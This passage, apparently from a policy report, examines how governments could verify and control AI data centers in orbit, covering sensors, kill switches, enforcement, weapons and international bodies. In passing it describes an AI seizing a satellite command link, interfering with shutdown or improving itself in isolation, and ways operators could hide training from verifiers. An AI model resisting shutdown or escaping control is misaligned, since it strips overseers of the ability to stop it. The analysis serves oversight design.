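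| Operating licence | Somebody permitted the chips to run | What they ran |
| Customer records | Who had access | What they wanted the answers for |

If the A100's best figure of 0.059 also held for this satellite, the operator could hide at most about 6% of its capacity, or roughly four GPUs' worth. All 72 GPUs would need 46 days at full speed to reach 10²⁵ operations, so four would need more than two years. The verifier could therefore be fairly confident that the satellite was not secretly training a large model from scratch.

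Adapting an existing model takes much less computation. A run of 10²¹ operations is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on more than 2 billion tokens, and the hidden 6% could do that in about two hours at top speed, or perhaps a day in practice. That might be enough to turn a general model into a specialist one. Current sensors are the best hope of catching such a short job, since Kimpson's monitor detected training within seconds. However, that test used one GPU and a small model, and the sensors would have to work as well on a satellite.

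An operator could also truthfully declare that a satellite runs only inference while using it for much of the computation for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer uses the results to improve it. The attempts are inference, so the satellite could run them and send the results to a data center in Virginia that updates the model. The satellite would pass every check. A rule that matters for safety should therefore also cover where the outputs go, which would have to be checked through customer records and contracts.

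The verifier should treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, because Kimpson's monitor also reacts to harmless undeclared work, and a mismatch in re-computation may come from radiation. The operator could respond by releasing the log for that period or repeating the job while the verifier watches the sensors.

### What secrecy rules out

Customers may choose orbit because they want privacy. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes orbital data centers that would hold bank ledgers, health records, government archives and defence data. Customers with such data won't accept a regulator reading it.

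A verifier can hold a hash of every job without learning anything about its contents, and can use a hash to attest a secret model without seeing its weights. A hash doesn't hide the use of a published model, because anyone can hash the public file and compare. Re-computation is more intrusive, since the facility that repeats a job needs the customer's data and the model. An AI company whose weights are worth billions of dollars would want that facility to be an enclave under joint guard, and a hospital might need its patients' consent or a legal exemption.

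Power sensors can also reveal more than the verifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even parts of users' text. Their own classifier worked nearly as well when they kept only one in every 256 of the probe's readings, so a verifier could install a slower sensor that records only enough to recognize training. The sensor could also send down only a signed yes or no, but the verifier could not then investigate a doubtful answer.

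*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* offers a useful model for cases where someone needs to know more. In the prototype, an AI working on confidential data could report a problem to the provider, but the system first recorded and signed the report, and the user could read exactly what the provider received. An orbital data center could handle regulators' questions the same way, so that customers would at least know what had left the enclave.

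Military workloads are the hardest to verify. Armed forces won't let foreign verifiers, and perhaps even domestic civilian ones, learn which models they run or when their satellites are busiest. Any realistic agreement would exempt military work, and an operator could then call a workload military to avoid inspection. A civilian satellite with even one military customer might become impossible to check, because its sensors and logs cover everyone who shares the chips. It would be better to keep exempt work on separate satellites and declare which ones they are. Other countries couldn't see what those satellites were running, but they could still count them and estimate their power from the size of their solar panels.

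## Enforcement after launch and operators outside the rules

Suppose the sensors on a satellite declared inference-only show three hours of training, and the operator refuses to explain. A government's options then depend on its legal reach (its right to give somebody an order) and its practical reach (its ability to make the order take effect).

A state's legal authority over a satellite service doesn't always match its practical power to stop it. Chile has no jurisdiction over an American satellite, but it can close a ground station on its own soil. Iran has had legal grounds to stop a service but not the means. In 2023 a board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, agreed that Starlink was serving Iranian users without Iran's permission. It asked the United States and Norway, which had filed Starlink's frequencies, to stop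 the service, but people in Iran kept using it with smuggled dishes.

### What a state can do to a satellite in orbit

| Measure | Whom it binds | How fast it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A company with money or business in the country | Months or years | Little for the state, but the satellite keeps running |
| Revoking a licence | The licence holder | Weeks or months | Customers lose service; someone must still steer the satellite |
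| Order to the operator | Companies and staff under the country's jurisdiction | Hours or days, if they obey | Lost service and possibly a lawsuit |
| Cutting ground links | Stations on the country's territory | Hours | Innocent customers lose service; commands stop along with data |
| Refusing later launches | Anyone who needs the country's rockets or launch sites | Years | Lost business for launch companies |
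| Remote shutdown | Satellites built to accept the command | Seconds or minutes, once in contact | Risk of theft, mistakes and abuse |
| Physical attack | Anyone | Minutes or hours, if a weapon is ready | Debris and possible retaliation |

Some of these measures interfere with one another. An operator steers its satellite by radio, so a regulator that revokes a radio licence has to still allow the transmissions needed to avoid collisions and dispose of the satellite. A government that cuts the ground links also cuts the path for a shutdown command, so it should send the command first.

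Cutting an operator's ground links is a weaker way to enforce the rules than it seems. In 2020 the Swedish Space Corporation, which runs stations in several countries, decided not to renew its contracts with Chinese customers. Those customers lost some useful sites, but China has stations of its own. An operator with laser links between its satellites can also send its traffic down somewhere else. Cutting links therefore works best when the operator's home government orders the company to close all of them.

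Refusing launches immediately stops a constellation from growing, but it then shrinks very slowly as hardware fails. If 9% of the computing capacity fails each year, as Forethought assumes, about half of it is still working after seven years.

### The Swarm case

In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, launched four satellites on an Indian rocket. Each was a quarter the size of a standard one-unit CubeSat. The FCC had dismissed the company's application weeks earlier because it doubted that radars could reliably track anything so small. Fortune (2018) described Swarm as the first company to launch satellites without permission from any government.

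According to the FCC's order, Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency discovered it. The agency also found unauthorized radio tests with weather balloons. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and report its launches in advance for three years.

The penalty would not deter the owner of an orbital data center. By Forethought's figures, the computers in a single 120-kilowatt AI1 satellite cost about $3 million. Other fines have been smaller still. In 2023 the FCC settled its first space debris case, against the television company Dish, for $150,000.

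The FCC had more leverage over Swarm's next launch. GeekWire reported that the agency temporarily set aside its permission for a set of larger satellites, three of which finally flew that December. Swarm wanted a constellation of 100 satellites and could not build a business without the FCC's consent, so it had a strong reason to settle. A company that already had its whole constellation in orbit would have had less reason to do so.

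The enforcement did not affect the four satellites, which stayed in orbit. The United States was responsible under the Outer Space Treaty for an activity that its regulator had refused to allow, and India, as a launching state, was liable for any damage. A check by the launch company would have prevented the problem and taken far less effort than eleven months of enforcement.

### Leicht's argument for a shutdown system

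In an essay of August 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments will lose much of their practical reach over AI if data centers move to orbit. The argument has six steps:

1. Data centers on the ground give governments a hold over AI, because officials can enter the building or cut off its electricity.
2. Much of the new compute of the 2030s may go into orbit. Leicht assumes this for the sake of argument and concedes that it might never work.
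3. A government keeps its legal authority over an American company's satellites but cannot physically reach them. If the company or the AI itself stops obeying, the government can only shoot down the satellites or hope that the company respects a court order.
4. Other kinds of leverage weaken too. AI agents will do most of the research, so the company will depend less on its employees, and it can replace a lost ground station.
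5. Control therefore shifts from many states and towns to a few launch sites and the federal agencies that regulate space, mainly the FAA and the FCC. One of those sites is Starbase, SpaceX's company town in Texas, where the mayor is a SpaceX executive.
6. Those agencies can stop future launches but not satellites already in orbit. A remote shutdown system therefore has to be in place before launch, along with rules on who may use it.

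Leicht adds that a very cautious government would want a dead man's switch, which stops the chips if they lose contact with the ground.

The fourth step is the least secure. Companies usually obey governments without military force, and the people who run an orbital data center live on the ground, where courts can fine or jail them. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities. The order would have had the same effect whether the models were running in Virginia or in orbit at 600 km.

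Leicht is thinking of more extreme cases, though. A company that believes it is weeks away from superintelligence might accept any fine, and loyal employees are no help if an AI has taken over the command link. Having staff on the ground makes such an emergency less likely but does not give the government a way to end one.

Because companies must replace their satellites, governments have leverage over one that wants to stay in business for ten years, but almost none in an emergency that lasts a week.

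Cutting all the ground links would do more. A constellation that cannot communicate earns nothing and can't easily harm anyone on Earth. Leicht worries that an AI might keep improving itself in isolation, but it would have only a fixed and slowly failing set of chips. The isolation has to be complete, however, because one dish in an uncooperative country could restore contact.

The most serious objection to a shutdown power is that it is dangerous. Leicht accepts this, calling remote oversight "tremendously power-concentrating" and warning against leaving it to an unconstrained executive. Someone could steal the key, or a president could threaten to switch off a company's hardware because the company had displeased him.

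A dead man's switch also needs a time limit, and no single limit protects against both jamming and the AI that the switch is meant to stop. If the chips stop after an hour without contact, an enemy can turn off the whole constellation by jamming its ground stations. If they run for several weeks, an honest operator can keep working through a long radio failure, but the AI can also keep running during that time. A better design would combine a fast shutdown command for emergencies with on-chip operating licences that expire after a few weeks. Several bodies could share the power to send the command. If any three of five key holders had to sign it, for instance, neither the president nor a thief with one key could send it alone.

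Leicht's conclusion is sound even if he underestimates how much leverage governments will keep. A separate shutdown circuit has to be designed into the satellite, and it should cost little compared with $3 million of computers. The government can decide later how much control of the circuit to hold itself. Starcloud's two 2027 satellites hardly need a shutdown key held by the federal government, but a fleet of several thousand might.

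### The AI Kill Switch Act

Leicht cites the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as an example of what Congress is already considering. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. Otherwise, he would have to introduce it again.

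The bill would require certain AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. It covers a model if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

If the Department of Homeland Security found that a serious incident had occurred, it could order the company to slow or stop the model. Serious incidents include an AI interfering with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and the Attorney General could take the company to court.

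The bill does not mention satellites. It would apply to a covered model wherever the chips were, but several of its provisions fit orbit badly:

- The company holds the switch, so the bill doesn't help if the company refuses to use it, which is the first emergency that Leicht describes.
- The government would check compliance through audits, data from the system, on-site inspection or other forensic work. Nobody can carry out an on-site inspection in orbit.
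- A satellite owner that only rents out GPUs does not operate the model and so would probably have no duties.
- A company's unreleased models are not covered, because it does not offer them to anyone.

The last gap also matters on the ground. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers only models that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. For the same reason, the bill would not cover a laboratory that secretly used its satellites to make an AI improve itself.

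The maximum fine may also be too low for a large constellation. If a GPU rents for $5 an hour, an AI1 satellite with 72 of them brings in about $8,600 a day, and a fleet of roughly 2,300 would earn the full $20 million in a day.

### Shooting satellites down

Leicht also makes what he calls a careful defence of weapons in space, meaning ground-based weapons that can hit satellites. He argues that if one country could run powerful AI in orbit and nobody could destroy it, nothing would deter that country from a reckless attempt to build superintelligence. Satellites are hard to hide or armour, so other countries could credibly threaten them if they built enough missiles. He would support building the missiles only if he were sure that orbital data centers were coming. He describes the weapons as "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal", and admits that building them in large numbers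 might end the industry.

Debris is the first difficulty. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that an attack in orbit can endanger unrelated satellites for years, including those used for weather forecasts, navigation and disaster response. China created more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 test. At the same rate, destroying a tenth of a one-gigawatt constellation of AI1 satellites, or about 800 satellites, would produce about 2.4 million pieces, many of which could stay in orbit for decades or longer.

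The attacker would also spend more than the defender. Forethought's figures suggest an AI1 might cost roughly $4 million to build, launch and run if launch prices fall to $100 per kilogram. The missile the US Navy used to destroy a failing satellite in 2008 cost about $10 million. Leicht expects the prospect of debris to deter attacks, because debris would do the most harm to the country with the most satellites. But it would also harm every country that relies on a weather satellite.

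The Lowy Institute is also concerned about escalation, because a government that lost an orbital data center to an attack might see it as the start of a wider campaign against its satellites. The institute wants states to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before anyone launches them, and to set up crisis channels between governments and operators so that nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. It would treat a purely civilian data center differently from one that supports targeting. That distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to chips that can serve both purposes.

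Deterrence also requires that a rival be able to detect a violation. Outsiders cannot tell from a distance whether a satellite's chips are being used to answer questions or to improve an AI, so a country that relied on missiles to prevent reckless research would have to fire on suspicion.

Leicht's premise that deterrence depends on these weapons is also doubtful. A country that runs AI in orbit still has launch sites, ground stations and chip factories on Earth. Rivals could threaten those, as drone attacks threatened data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the recent war with Iran. They could also jam or hack the satellites. Such attacks are dangerous too, but they don't fill an orbit with fragments, and an attacker can stop jamming.

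### Choosing a lenient state

Fines, orders and shutdown keys all depend on a government that wants to use them. A company that dislikes its regulator can look for another one, and a space company can use different countries for different steps. It might incorporate in one country, which then has to supervise it, but file its radio frequencies through a second and launch from a third.

Small states have offered satellite companies access to ITU filings for decades. Only governments can file plans with the ITU, and an early filing gives a system priority over later ones. In 1988 Tonga began claiming positions for 16 communications satellites, far more than it could use, and leased out some of the positions it kept. In 2021 Rwanda filed for two constellations with a total of about 327,000 satellites for E-Space, a start-up founded by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler.

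Foreign licences are common in the American market too. According to the FCC's *Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026), foreign governments license about a quarter of the more than 200 satellite systems that the FCC had approved by March. Gibraltar licenses at least as many of these foreign systems as Japan does, and Papua New Guinea at least as many as Spain.

A company may choose a country for its taxes, or because the country already has a good place in the ITU's queue, so these numbers don't prove that the operators wanted weak rules. The risk is that a government with a handful of space officials has to supervise thousands of computers that it can't inspect, run by a company that could easily leave.

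A company that depends on American rockets gains little from a lenient home state, because the FAA also reviews foreign payloads. That could change as other countries build launch sites. Leicht lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democracies with suitable geography for the orbits that data centers need, and expects some companies to choose among them to get better terms or to escape the US government. None of these countries is lawless, but they would be competing for the same customers.

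### Market access

A country can bar its residents from using satellites that don't meet its standards. This works against companies based in lenient states because they need customers in rich countries.

The United States already controls access for radio services by requiring foreign-licensed satellites to get the FCC's approval before they communicate with ground stations there. Under rules from 1997, the FCC presumes it should approve a satellite for most services if the licensing state belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), as Luxembourg, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda do. For other states, and for satellite television, the applicant must show that American satellites can compete fairly in its home market. The FCC also considers national security and foreign policy, and generally holds foreign satellites to its own technical standards. It began charging them regulatory fees in 2020.

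The FCC now wants tougher rules for foreign satellite companies and is due to vote on a proposal on 17 December 2026. Foreign companies would face the same types of restrictions in the United States that their home countries impose on American companies, according to Chairman Brendan Carr, quoted in Neenan's *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (2026). Wiley Rein's *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* (2026) lists the proposal as a notice of proposed rulemaking, so a yes vote would only open it for comment.

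The proposal would do little about lenient states and might make matters worse. It punishes countries for restricting American companies, but a country that attracts operators by imposing no requirements has no restrictions to copy. The obvious target is the European Union, whose draft Space Act would impose extra requirements on foreign operators. If the EU required American companies to declare their chips, the FCC might treat that as a trade barrier.

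*Comments to the FCC Regarding Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports applying the fair-competition test to every foreign system, whether or not its home country belongs to the WTO. Satellite companies are more cautious. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Should be Slow to Block U.S. Market Access, Satellite Companies Say* reports that an industry group representing SpaceX and Blue Origin warns against "tit-for-tat escalation", and that the French operator Eutelsat argues the FCC should wait because the EU may still revise its act.

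Another European draft, the Digital Networks Act that the European Commission proposed in January 2026, comes closer to what AI policy needs. As the FCC describes it, if a non-EU country has filed a satellite's frequencies, the operator would have to show that this country can resolve harmful interference and has tools for "immediate accountability in case of unlawful use". Under a similar test for computing, the operator would have to show that the home state can find out who is using the chips and have the chips shut down.

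Any such test would have to apply to the sale of computing rather than the radio link. An American bank could reach a Rwandan-licensed satellite over the internet through a ground station in Chile, and the FCC would have nothing to approve. Congress could instead forbid large companies to buy computing from operators that fail the test. Banks and hospitals would comply, but customers seeking secrecy might not, and governments that run military satellites don't need foreign customers.

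### China

China can build an orbital data center without any other country's permission. It has its own rockets, launch sites and ground stations, and it has already flown a domestic GPU. If a Chinese company launches Chinese chips on a Chinese rocket, the United States has no legal authority over the satellite. The United States also cannot pressure China by refusing launches, because China does not depend on American rockets.

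American controls can still affect how much computing China gets for its money. Chinese companies have trouble buying the best chips, and Chinese factories have a harder time making equally efficient ones because they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. An operator on the ground can compensate for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but an operator in orbit has to launch more solar panels and radiators to do the same.

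Forethought's model roughly estimates that, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, everything other than the computers costs $22.6 billion per gigawatt in orbit, compared with $11.2 billion to $16.9 billion on the ground in the United States. A chip that needs twice the power for the same work doubles these costs, so chip controls impose a larger penalty in orbit than on land as long as launches are expensive. At $100 per kilogram, the figure in orbit falls to $9.4 billion, so the extra penalty would disappear if China developed a rocket as cheap as SpaceX hopes Starship will be.

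Controls on rocket technology may therefore matter as much as controls on chips, but they can only delay a country with such an experienced space programme. China also has leverage. Leicht notes that it more or less monopolizes the supply chain for solar panels, which American constellations would need in enormous quantities. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in the most efficient solar cells for spacecraft.

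A US rule requiring American operators to identify their customers would keep Chinese companies from renting American satellites unnoticed, even without China's help. But a limit on the total amount of AI computing in orbit would achieve little unless China accepted it too.

### What international bodies could contribute

| Body | Is China a member? | Is Russia a member? | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
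| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Yes | Common export rules for chips and satellites that change hands in orbit |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Yes | Limits on the spread of rockets |
| ITU | Yes | Yes | Early notice of planned constellations |
| UN space committee | Yes | Yes | Standard register entries and crisis contacts |

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each member puts those lists into its own law. The EU takes much of its dual-use list from the Arrangement. The members could agree that handing over control of listed chips in orbit counts as a transfer. This would extend to Europe and Japan a rule that the United States has only for whole spacecraft. But every member has to consent, including Russia. In 2024 the United States and several allies avoided this requirement by adopting matching national controls,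 outside the Arrangement, on quantum computers and chip-making tools.

The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports of rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. They normally refuse to export complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Any rocket that can put a large data center into orbit exceeds that limit, so the regime slows the spread of launch capability and limits the number of countries where an operator could escape review. It can also hinder friendly countries that want their own launchers. Extending it to AI chips would be hard to justify, because it is meant to control the means of delivering weapons.

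Almost every country is a member of the ITU, which receives plans years before launch. To prevent hoarding, the ITU gives operators further deadlines once the first seven years are over. An operator must then launch 10% of its constellation within two years, half within five and all of it within seven, or have its filing cut back. The FCC's deadlines for Starmind follow the same pattern. The ITU could ask governments to mark which filings are for computing satellites. But its treaty powers concern radio interference, so it has no basis for judging what the chips do, and laser links fall outside its rules. It also cannot punish anyone, as Iran found. Its next big treaty conference is due to meet in Shanghai in October 2027.

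The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has more than 100 members, drafted the main space treaties but has not produced a new one since 1979. It now works through voluntary guidelines, and the 21 it adopted in 2019 on keeping space usable took most of a decade. The committee could agree on a standard way to describe computing satellites in national registers, and it would be a sensible place to set up the crisis contacts that the Lowy Institute proposes, but it could not realistically establish inspections or a shared shutdown power.

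All four bodies work by consensus, either by rule or by habit, and their members want different things. The United States has the largest plans for orbit and little wish to limit them. China has no reason to accept rules that would preserve an American lead, and small states value the income and influence that filings bring. Governments are also reluctant to sign limits that nobody can verify, and limits on AI workloads are especially hard to check. The export-control groups might agree more easily without Russia, but China would still be outside them. The UN bodies include China, so they can agree only on modest measures.

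A smaller agreement among the countries that supply chips and launches looks more achievable. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on chip-making machines similar to those of the United States, without a new treaty. These three countries, with Taiwan, South Korea, New Zealand and France, could refuse chips, launches and ground stations to any operator that will not declare its hardware and show that it can shut that hardware down. A company in a lenient state would then have very few suppliers outside China.
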